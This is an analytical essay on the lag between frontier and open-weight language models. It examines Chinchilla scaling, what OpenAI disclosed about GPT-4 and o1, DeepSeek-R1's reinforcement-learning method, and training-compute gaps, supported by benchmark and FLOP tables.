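Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between a larger model and more data. At six operations per parameter per token, the training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. If C is fixed, a model twice as large can train on only half as much data.

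Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and found that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times the compute, a developer should use ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' exponents would have given 29 times the parameters and only 3.5 times the tokens. For the large models of 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues' finding meant using about 20 tokens per parameter.

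DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Predicted loss due to limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Predicted loss due to limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
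| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Chinchilla's MMLU score was higher than forecasters had expected any model to reach by June 2023.

The two rows on loss use a formula from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The first number is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. By this formula, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.03 compared with Gopher, but its extra data lowers it by 0.06.

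Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI fitted this formula because they couldn't reproduce one of the paper's three estimates. They recovered 240 of DeepMind's results by reading the positions and colours of the dots on a graph. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20. Its confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the paper's other two methods, so the paper's main advice was still right. By the corrected formula, a follower who trusted the faulty fit would have wasted only about 15% of its compute.

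The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much compute the advice could have saved. With the better ratio, a developer could have reached GPT-3's predicted loss with about 60% of GPT-3's compute, and Gopher's with about half of Gopher's. Matching the predicted loss of Megatron-Turing NLG, a Microsoft and Nvidia model with 530 billion parameters trained on only 270 billion tokens, would have taken about a third of its compute. These figures are extrapolated from DeepMind's data, but they suggest that the developers using the most compute had the most to gain.

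### How followers used it

The table below gives the ratio of tokens to parameters for GPT-3 and later open-weight models. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | at most 2.4 | at most 4.3 × 10²³ |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 2.2 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 3.1 | 3.6 × 10²³ |
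| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 22 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 29 | 8.1 × 10²³ |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 19 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 214 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 26 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The limits for OPT-175B assume that Meta used its chips no more efficiently for that model than it later did for LLaMA.

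The ratio of training tokens to parameters rose about sevenfold from GLM-130B to LLaMA-65B. The developers of the three open-weight models from 2022 had probably settled their plans before they could act on the Chinchilla paper. Meta had time to use it, and Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) say in *LLaMA* that the Chinchilla scaling laws inspired their approach, which is clear evidence of adoption.

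Followers soon went well past the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained its smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, and the model was still improving when training ended. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. It ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for a small model trained for longer. Epoch AI found that the ratio of tokens to parameters in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that by August 2025 recent models used 20 times as much data per parameter as the rule suggests.

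Some of that growth comes from a change in model design. Epoch AI counts only active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, and in many newer models these are a small share of the total. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, but only 22 per total parameter. The later growth is therefore weak evidence of the Chinchilla paper's influence, because much of it reflects cheaper ways to run models.

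### Did the lag shrink after Chinchilla?

Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models starts only in January 2023, but MMLU scores give a rough picture of the earlier period. GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University in China, scored 44.8%, about the same as GPT-3 (43.9%), which was 27 months older. Six months after GLM-130B, LLaMA-65B scored 63.4%, higher than Gopher, which DeepMind had announced 14 months before LLaMA-65B. LLaMA-65B scored below Chinchilla on MMLU but above it on all five common-sense tests for which Touvron and colleagues list both scores. So an open-weight model had roughly matched Chinchilla after 11 months.

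Part of this large apparent fall in the lag comes from DeepMind's delay in announcing Gopher. Measured from the end of the leader's training instead of the announcement, the lag was about 34 months for GPT-3 and 26 for Gopher. The followers were also very different, since Meta had far more money and staff than a university.

The Chinchilla paper doesn't explain all of Meta's progress either. The LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and Meta trained it with a sixth of the chip-hours it had used for OPT-175B, on the same type of chip. But the corrected formula predicts a slightly higher loss for this model than for GPT-3 (2.05 against 2.01). Something besides the ratio of data to parameters must have helped, such as cleaner data or a better design. Touvron and colleagues took one design change from Google's PaLM and another from EleutherAI, so they drew on several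 publications.

OpenAI also knew the Chinchilla paper, and the GPT-4 report cites it among the evidence that loss falls predictably with compute. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, a little over four months after the Chinchilla paper came out. OpenAI may have followed the paper's advice or worked it out independently, but it hasn't published GPT-4's ratio of training tokens to parameters. GPT-4 came out 18 days after LLaMA and scored 23 points higher on MMLU. Followers had clearly adopted the Chinchilla method, but there is no good evidence that it brought them closer to the frontier.

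### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

The GPT-4 report says little about how OpenAI built the model, but it does describe how the company predicted its performance. OpenAI fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the final loss, and the prediction was accurate. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve most of the problems in HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. Those predictions were good too, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems.

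Rivals couldn't copy the forecast, because OpenAI left out the values of the constants a, b and c, and its graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

Meta later built its own forecasting method, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Using one of the methods in the Chinchilla paper, it trained small models at a range of compute budgets up to 10²² FLOP and found the best size for each. Extrapolating to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gave an ideal model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. That is twice the Chinchilla ratio, so Meta had reused DeepMind's method but needed its own experiments to find the right ratio. Meta also forecast the finished model's score on a set of school science questions quite accurately.

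One useful detail that the GPT-4 report did disclose was that OpenAI had trained the model on some practice problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Meta cites this as the precedent for trying something similar near the end of training its own models. Its 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24% on GSM8K, but the effect on its 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. Meta left the practice problems out of the final training data.

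### Does secrecy explain the 16 months?

Sixteen months is probably a slight overestimate of how long open-weight models took to match GPT-4. Meta compared Llama 3.1 405B with a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, not the original, and Llama 3.1 did better on 14 of 16 tests. Since that open-weight model was so good, an earlier one may already have matched the original GPT-4, and Epoch AI's more lenient method finds a tie after 14 months. In the May 2026 edition of the index, Epoch AI gives the June 2023 version of GPT-4 an ECI of 121.8, four points below the original, so a comparison with that version could give a shorter lag.

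Open-weight developers were already more than a year behind on some measures when GPT-4 came out. From LLaMA-65B to Llama 3.1 405B, Meta gained 24 points on MMLU in 17 months, or about 1.4 points a month. The frontier had gained 19 points in under 12 months between Chinchilla and GPT-4, or about 1.6 a month. Meta was improving almost as fast as the frontier had, so much of the 16-month lag existed before OpenAI withheld anything. This comparison is rough, because MMLU is only one test and points near the top of the scale may be harder to gain. But Cloutier and colleagues also found a large gap on their combined benchmarks, where Llama 2-70B scored 39.9 in July 2023, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4.

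A later case suggests that secrecy mattered even less. OpenAI didn't publish a recipe for GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, yet Cloutier and colleagues count DeepSeek-V3 as having matched it only seven months later, in December. GPT-4o was a much smaller advance over earlier models than GPT-4 had been, and by then followers had more experience and better chips.

Lack of computing power was probably a bigger obstacle than the missing details. GPT-4 took about 38 times as much compute as LLaMA-65B. Meta trained LLaMA-65B on 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and at the speed it reports, a run of GPT-4's size on those chips would have taken more than two years. The 16,384 newer H100 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 could have done it in about 37 days. So even if OpenAI had published everything in March 2023, Meta would have needed a much larger cluster to train a similar model. The United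 States had also restricted Chinese developers' access to advanced chips since October 2022.

Few open-weight developers attempted a run of that size. The first open-weight model above 10²⁵ FLOP in Epoch AI's table is Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024, 15 months after GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 followed on consecutive days in July. Llama 2, which Meta released four months after GPT-4, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as LLaMA-65B.

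Secrecy may have contributed to this delay. If OpenAI had said how much compute GPT-4 took, Meta might have planned a larger run sooner. OpenAI may also have had more efficient methods, since Llama 3.1 took nearly twice GPT-4's compute to do somewhat better. But Meta says it chose a standard architecture and that its gains came mainly from better data and more compute, so it didn't need to know GPT-4's architecture. However, knowing how OpenAI had chosen and cleaned its data might have saved Meta some work.

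GPT-4's level was also taking less compute to reach. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as tying with GPT-4 in May 2024, and estimates that DeepSeek-V2.5, which is based on DeepSeek-V2, took less than a tenth of GPT-4's compute. A follower that couldn't afford a training run like GPT-4's in 2023 could match GPT-4 a year later by waiting for better methods, even though OpenAI had still not published its own.

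### How long did closed followers take?

Other closed developers didn't have OpenAI's recipe either. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was a significant advance over GPT-4 on WeirdML when it came out in March 2024, 12 months after GPT-4. Since it did more than match GPT-4 on this test, another closed model may have caught up sooner.

So the best open-weight developers took two to four months longer than Anthropic. Both had the same GPT-4 report, so its omissions don't directly explain the difference. Anthropic may have had extra informal knowledge, because former OpenAI researchers founded it and several of them had worked on GPT-3, but they left well before GPT-4 finished training.

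Followers also matched GPT-4 sooner than they had matched GPT-3, even though OpenAI had published GPT-3's method:

| Leading model | Method published? | Wait for a closed follower | Wait for an open-weight follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | yes | 18 to 19 months (Gopher) | 27 months (GLM-130B) |
| GPT-4 | no | 12 months (Claude 3 Opus) | 16 months (Llama 3.1 405B) |

If publishing the method were the main influence on the lag, these waits should be the other way round. But by 2023 more companies were building large models and spending far more on them, which could easily have outweighed any effect of secrecy. The closed-model comparison also depends on DeepMind's decision to hold back Gopher. Cottier estimates that without that delay, the wait for Gopher would have been a little shorter than the wait for Claude 3 Opus. The difference between the open-weight waits is larger, but the 27-month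 wait was partly due to a lack of interest in copying GPT-3.

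## Did the lag shrink after o1 and DeepSeek-R1?

Open-weight developers matched o1-preview, the first version of o1, in 4.3 months, much sooner than they had matched GPT-4, even though OpenAI's disclosure left out the method. They took about seven months to match the full o1, and longer still to match the leading models that came out after DeepSeek published a method and the weights for R1.

### What OpenAI disclosed with o1

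OpenAI announced o1 and released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), explains that the company used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. Two graphs plot o1's accuracy on AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematics students in the United States, one against the compute spent on reinforcement learning and the other against the compute the model uses to answer. In both, accuracy rises steadily on a logarithmic scale of compute, so each doubling of compute adds roughly the same number of points.

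Kaplan and colleagues had shown that more training compute makes a model better at predicting text. OpenAI's graphs gave rivals two other reasons to use more compute, and OpenAI measured the benefit in exam scores. On the AIME, a math exam, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when it used a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000.

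OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, training problems or amount of compute behind o1. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary. It cited monitoring the reasoning for signs of manipulation and "competitive advantage" among its reasons. However, the announcement included several examples of o1-preview's full reasoning, so rivals could see what they were trying to produce.

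Outsiders worked out a fair amount from OpenAI's announcement of o1. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, credits the computer scientist Sasha Rush with pointing out that one sentence showed OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to the model's chain of thought and needed relatively little data. The post concludes that o1 uses no separate search program and that OpenAI chose the simplest approach available. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison described o1 as an extension of "think step by step" prompting, which researchers had introduced in May 2022.

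Even with the outline, DeepSeek also tried two methods that it said did not work well: scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps.

### How long followers took

Epoch AI found that o1 beat the best downloadable model of the time, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. Phi-4 came out in December 2024, so these gaps date from after the full o1's release, not from September.

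By then, followers had shown their own reasoning models. DeepSeek put a preview of R1 on its chat site on 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview. About a week later, Alibaba released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview and reported that it beat o1-preview on AIME and MATH but not on GPQA. Google followed with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, and Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, a closed reasoning model, and published a report on how it had used reinforcement learning.

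R1 is the first open-weight model that clearly matched o1-preview across many tests. *How far behind are open models?* reports that R1 crossed several of o1-preview's thresholds, and in the May 2026 edition of the ECI, R1 scores 139.9 to o1-preview's 136.0. If Alibaba's own results on the two mathematics tests were enough to establish a match, the lag would be only two and a half months.

It's less clear whether R1 matched the full o1. The table compares OpenAI's September 2024 results with those in the peer-reviewed R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

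| Test | o1-preview | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| MATH | 85.5% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |

R1 beat o1 on competition mathematics and programming, but on graduate-level science it scored below even o1-preview. Each company ran its own tests, so small differences mean little. But on mathematics alone, DeepSeek appeared to have caught up with o1 about a month after its full release.

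On Epoch AI's ECI, a broader measure, R1 is three points below o1. DeepSeek's updated R1, released on 28 May 2025, is within one point of o1 in both the October 2025 and May 2026 editions of the index. If that counts as a tie, the lag was 5.3 months from o1's full release in December 2024. The first open-weight model to score clearly higher than o1 was a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3, released on 25 July 2025, which makes the lag 7.2 months.

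But OpenAI had published o1's scores in September, three months before most people could use the model. Counted from that announcement, the lag is 8.5 months for the updated R1 and 10.4 months for Qwen3. Cloutier and colleagues also give 8.5 months for the reasoning era, which seemed to conflict with the figure of 4.3 months. The two figures would agree if Cloutier and colleagues measured the time taken to match the full o1, counting from o1-preview's release.

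Followers took longer on WeirdML, a private benchmark. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that neither version of R1 had matched o1 there. Eleven months after o1-preview came out, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 had roughly caught up with DeepSeek, but no open-weight model had matched o1.

Google passed o1 a little over three months after o1's full release, much faster than the open-weight developers. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 25 March 2025, scores 145.1 on the ECI, against 142.8 for o1. Alibaba had the same public information as Google but took more than twice as long.

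### Was it enough to know that o1 worked?

Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI uses reasoning models as an example of the "four minute mile" effect. Several labs followed o1 within months, some using several times less training compute, although OpenAI had published only an outline. On this reading, OpenAI's most valuable disclosure was that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked and kept improving with more compute.

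The timing is consistent with OpenAI's announcement of o1 having influenced when other developers released similar models. No developer had released a comparable model before September 2024, and at least four released or previewed one in the following 19 weeks. That cluster would be quite a coincidence if each had been working to its own schedule.

However, the developers might have clustered because they all followed the same earlier research. Cloutier and colleagues write that every major laboratory was publishing work on test-time compute (the compute a model uses to answer) by mid-2024. They add that OpenAI had given earlier hints, including a paper on rewarding correct steps of reasoning and its hiring of Noam Brown, who is known for poker programs that plan ahead. DeepSeek had published a paper on mathematical reasoning in early 2024 that included the algorithm it later used for R1.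 If rivals were already close, the announcement may have saved them only weeks.

Alternatively, the method may have been easy to copy. The rumour that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models in about two weeks would suggest this, if it is true. If the main experiments take only two weeks, DeepSeek could have started in September and still had a preview ready by November. It would then be hard to tell from the ten-week wait whether DeepSeek had begun work earlier, even though ten weeks seems too short for a project that started from nothing.

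These explanations are compatible, and I think (to the extent the record allows a judgement) the likeliest story combines them: 

the ingredients were public, but o1 told developers which of many possible directions deserved their effort.

OpenAI's secrecy about its method probably delayed DeepSeek only a little. DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which it released on 26 December 2024, only 25 days before R1. Even if DeepSeek had known OpenAI's full method in September, it could not have trained R1 until V3 was ready. Knowing the method might have saved DeepSeek a month or two, or helped it get better results from an older base model.

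This also helps explain why o1-preview's lead was so much shorter than GPT-4's. Matching GPT-4 took a far larger training run than open-weight developers had attempted, but o1's advantage came largely from a new method applied after the main training run. Ho thinks reasoning brought a much larger gain in efficiency than most other innovations. Such a lead can appear suddenly, and rivals can close it just as fast once they learn the method.

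### What DeepSeek disclosed with R1

DeepSeek released much more than OpenAI had. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that accompanied the model, describes the training stages. DeepSeek also publicly released the weights, samples of its data, and several smaller models trained on R1's outputs.

The algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, a program scores each answer, and the training compares each score with the rest of the group:

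advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets 4 right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

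DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero this way, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a program set the rewards by simple rules. It checked the answer by matching it to the known solution or running the code, and it checked that the model had used the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches.

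R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek used four stages for R1:

1. It trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the model generate many answers, kept the best, and trained on about 800,000 samples that also covered writing and other ordinary tasks.
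4. It applied reinforcement learning again, to all kinds of request, and added rewards from a model of human preferences.

The extra stages barely changed the AIME score, which ended at 79.8%. They had a larger effect on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model responds to general requests, where the score rose from 24.7 for R1-Zero to 87.6 for R1. So a follower with a good enough base model could get most of the mathematical ability from the simplest part of the recipe. Guo and colleagues conclude that the main requirements are hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute.

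### Did other developers speed up after R1?

Other developers adopted the method quickly. Alibaba's spring 2025 report on Qwen3 describes four stages of training much like DeepSeek's, including GRPO. Mistral used a modified version of GRPO for its first reasoning models, released that June.

The table also gives the gap without DeepSeek, to show whether adoption brought these developers closer to the frontier. The gaps are in ECI points, and the scores come from an edition of the index that Epoch AI published after December 2025.

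| Release | Frontier's ECI | Gap to best open-weight model | Gap without DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before o1-preview, September 2024 | 130.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.4 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 142.3 | 3.0 | 11.5 |
| o3, mid-April 2025 | 146.8 | 7.4 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3, end of April 2025 | 146.8 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
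| Qwen3's reasoning version, July 2025 | 148.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 154.0 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

Excluding DeepSeek's models, the gap fell from 11.5 points when R1 came out to 3.5 six months later, as one would expect if R1's method helped other open-weight developers. The first Qwen3 model came out 99 days after R1, about as long as Ho allows for a training run, and scored almost exactly the same as R1.

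But nearly all of this improvement comes from Alibaba, which had released a reasoning model two months before R1 and might have reached the same level in 2025 without DeepSeek's paper. Meta also had the paper, and had far more compute than DeepSeek, but its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scores 132.7, below o1-preview. Maverick was not a reasoning model, and Meta may have settled its design before R1 came out. Even so, publishing a method doesn't guarantee that every capable follower will use it promptly.

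The improvement also didn't last. By November 2025 the gap was as large as it had been just after o1-preview. The time it took to match each new leader also grew:

| Leading model | First open-weight model with a higher ECI | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Phi-4, December 2024 | 5.7 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| o1, December 2024 | Qwen3's reasoning version, July 2025 | 7.2 months |
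| o3, April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8.4 months |

These waits come from the May 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index, except for Phi-4's score, which comes from the earlier edition. If R1's disclosure had been the main influence on the lag, followers should have matched o3 and GPT-5 faster than they matched o1-preview, but they took about twice as long. The lag on private benchmarks also grew over the same period, though other measures of the lag since January 2025 disagree. R1 may still have helped, because the waits could have been longer without it.

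The leaders could also read DeepSeek's paper, but OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1, so it can't have needed R1 to build it. Google also had a reasoning model by then, and Anthropic released one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only five weeks after R1. The leaders probably widened their lead again mostly through their own work and greater compute, and less through anything they learned from DeepSeek.

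R1 also affected the open-weight lag by changing what other companies released. According to Ho, several Chinese labs began publishing their weights after R1. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek as a reason for making ERNIE 4.5 open.

### Later work on scaling reinforcement learning

OpenAI's graphs showed that more reinforcement learning helped, but they gave rivals no formula for planning a large run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (October 2025), supplied one. They used more than 400,000 hours of chip time on experiments and fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

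R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the share of problems the model solves after training with compute C, R₀ is its starting score, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. A curve with a ceiling makes more sense than a straight line on a logarithmic scale, because no model can score more than 100%.

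Khatri and colleagues found that some training recipes have higher ceilings than others, while many detailed choices affect only how quickly the model approaches its ceiling. A developer can therefore fit the curve to a short run and abandon a recipe with a low ceiling before starting a long one. They tested this by predicting the results of a 100,000 chip-hour run from its early part.

The paper's formula should be most useful to followers, who can least afford a failed run, but it has had no visible effect on the lag so far. The gap was 8.7 points in November 2025, too soon for the paper to have made a difference, and averaged 8 points from January to May 2026. Seven months is a short time to see an effect, and leaders can use the formula too.

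The paper is also a poor test of what happens when leaders publish, because its authors worked mainly at Meta, which was a follower by then, and at universities. OpenAI had plotted a curve of this general kind a year earlier, so the leading laboratories may already have had their own versions. In that case, followers would have learned something from the paper that leaders already knew, and the gap could narrow as followers used it. The models that would show this may not have been released before Epoch AI's comparison ended in May 2026.

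## How far do training compute and export controls explain the lag?

Followers probably stay behind largely because they have far less compute than leaders. But the compute gap doesn't explain the length of the lag well. In January 2026 the best open-weight model was almost three years behind the frontier in training compute but less than a year behind in capability. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could buy as many chips as they could pay for, yet they didn't consistently catch up faster than Chinese developers.

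### The lag measured in training compute

The 2024 study that TIME reported compared open and closed models on training compute as well as benchmark scores, because compute had historically been a good proxy for capability. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, the study found that open models' benchmark scores lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

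The table instead measures the lag in compute, as the number of months from a closed model to the first open-weight model trained with at least as much. Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI, which labels each one confident, likely or speculative.

| Closed model | Training compute (FLOP) | First open-weight model with as much | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.2 × 10²³ | OPT-175B or BLOOM, 2022 | 23 to 26 months |
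| Gopher, December 2021 | 5.0 × 10²³ | LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | 14 months |
| GPT-3.5 (early version), March 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ (speculative) | Falcon-180B, September 2023 | 18 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months |

The time followers took to match a leading closed model fell after GPT-3, with no clear trend since. The lag for GPT-4, whose method OpenAI withheld, was within about two months of the lag for Gopher, whose method DeepMind published. This similarity makes sense if money and chips determine how soon a developer can attempt a run of a given size. The Chinchilla paper showed developers how to divide their compute between model size and training data, but they still had to obtain the compute.

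After July 2024, the best open-weight models were no longer the ones with the largest training runs. xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, with about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nine times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. The leading Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K2.5 each used between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the compute used for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, so it was at least 34 months behind the frontier in compute. But it was already more capable than o3, which had been released nine months earlier.

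R1's paper can't have started this shift, because DeepSeek had already trained DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on, with only 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek released V3 a month before it described R1's method.

### Matching a leader with a tenth of the compute

Two pairs of models in Epoch AI's May 2026 data show how much less compute a follower can need for a similar score:

| | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
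|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ (likely) | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ (confident) | 142.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ (likely) | 148.2 |

DeepSeek used about an eighth of Anthropic's compute, and Moonshot used about an eleventh of OpenAI's. The second comparison is weaker, because Kimi K2.5 scored almost two points below GPT-5 and Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative. If OpenAI used half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, it used less than six times as much as Moonshot.

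These savings don't necessarily come from what followers learned from the leaders' publications. A saving can be even larger when the follower couldn't have studied the leader's model. DeepSeek released the original R1 four weeks before xAI announced Grok 3, and in Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models, R1 scored slightly higher (139.3 against 138.7) with about one eighty-eighth of the compute. Anson Ho suspects that Grok 3 and its successor, Grok 4, were inefficient for their size. A leader may have used much more compute than its model's score required.

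Leaders can make similar savings themselves. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, with 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about an eighth of the 4 × 10²⁵ that Ho gives as a "speculative guesstimate" for o1, and gpt-oss-120b scores only about two points lower than o1. OpenAI already knew how it had built o1, so this saving did not come from learning a rival's secrets.

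Followers also invent their own methods. DeepSeek developed GRPO, its reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a design called MLA that reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. Some of the savings may come from training on the outputs of stronger models. A model can also make up for less training by reasoning longer on each answer, which uses compute that isn't counted in the training figures. scaling01 thinks Kimi K3, for instance, still reasons less efficiently than competing American models.

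The figures also cover only the final training run. According to Ho, AI labs use most of their compute for experiments. Suppose a leader uses 80 units of compute for its final run and 320 for experiments, while a follower uses 10 and 90. The leader then uses eight times as much compute as the follower for the final run, but only four times as much in total.

The error can also go the other way. If the leader publishes which experiments failed, the follower might need only 10 units for experiments instead of 90. Its project would then be 20 times smaller than the leader's, but the final runs would still differ by a factor of eight. Comparisons of final runs therefore leave out the saving that publications seem most likely to provide, which is fewer wasted experiments.

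### How fast does training get cheaper?

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given score every year, and some of this would happen even if followers learned nothing from leaders. To work out how much of a saving is ordinary progress, we need a yearly rate:

yearly saving = (total saving)^(12 / months taken)

This gives wildly different answers for different pairs of models:

| Earlier model | Later model with a similar ECI | Saving | Time | Yearly rate |
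|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Mixtral 8x22B (speculative) | 9-fold | 10 months | 14-fold |
| o1 (speculative) | gpt-oss-120b | 8-fold | 8 months | 28-fold |
| GPT-5 (speculative) | Kimi K2.5 | 11-fold | 6 months | 170-fold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1, updated version | 8-fold | 3 months | 4,000-fold |

The last rate can't describe steady progress. If it continued for a year, a developer could train the equal of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a fortieth of GPT-3's compute. The calculation wrongly assumes that the follower was just as efficient as the leader on the day the leader released its model. DeepSeek was probably already much more efficient than that, so the saving should be spread over far more than three months. Even the first rate depends on the starting date. Counting from GPT-4's original release in March 2023 lowers it from 14-fold to between seven- and eightfold.

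Comparing followers with each other gives a much lower rate. Alibaba's July 2025 reasoning version of Qwen3 scores 145.8 and took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December, scores 146.5 and took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute therefore fell by about 12% in four months, or roughly 1.5-fold a year. This rate is probably an underestimate, because V3.2 scores a little higher and neither developer was trying to reach a fixed score with as little compute as possible. Over the year from the original R1 to Kimi K2.5, the best open-weight score rose by eight points while training compute rose by only about 45%.

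So followers can probably save compute faster when catching up than the field as a whole does, but the highest rates are mostly artefacts. How much of the 11-fold saving ordinary progress explains depends on its true rate. If ordinary progress cuts the compute needed for training threefold a year, it accounts for less than a twofold saving over the six months between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, and most of the 11-fold saving needs another explanation. If the rate is 28-fold a year, ordinary progress accounts for a fivefold saving and leaves only about a factor of two to explain.

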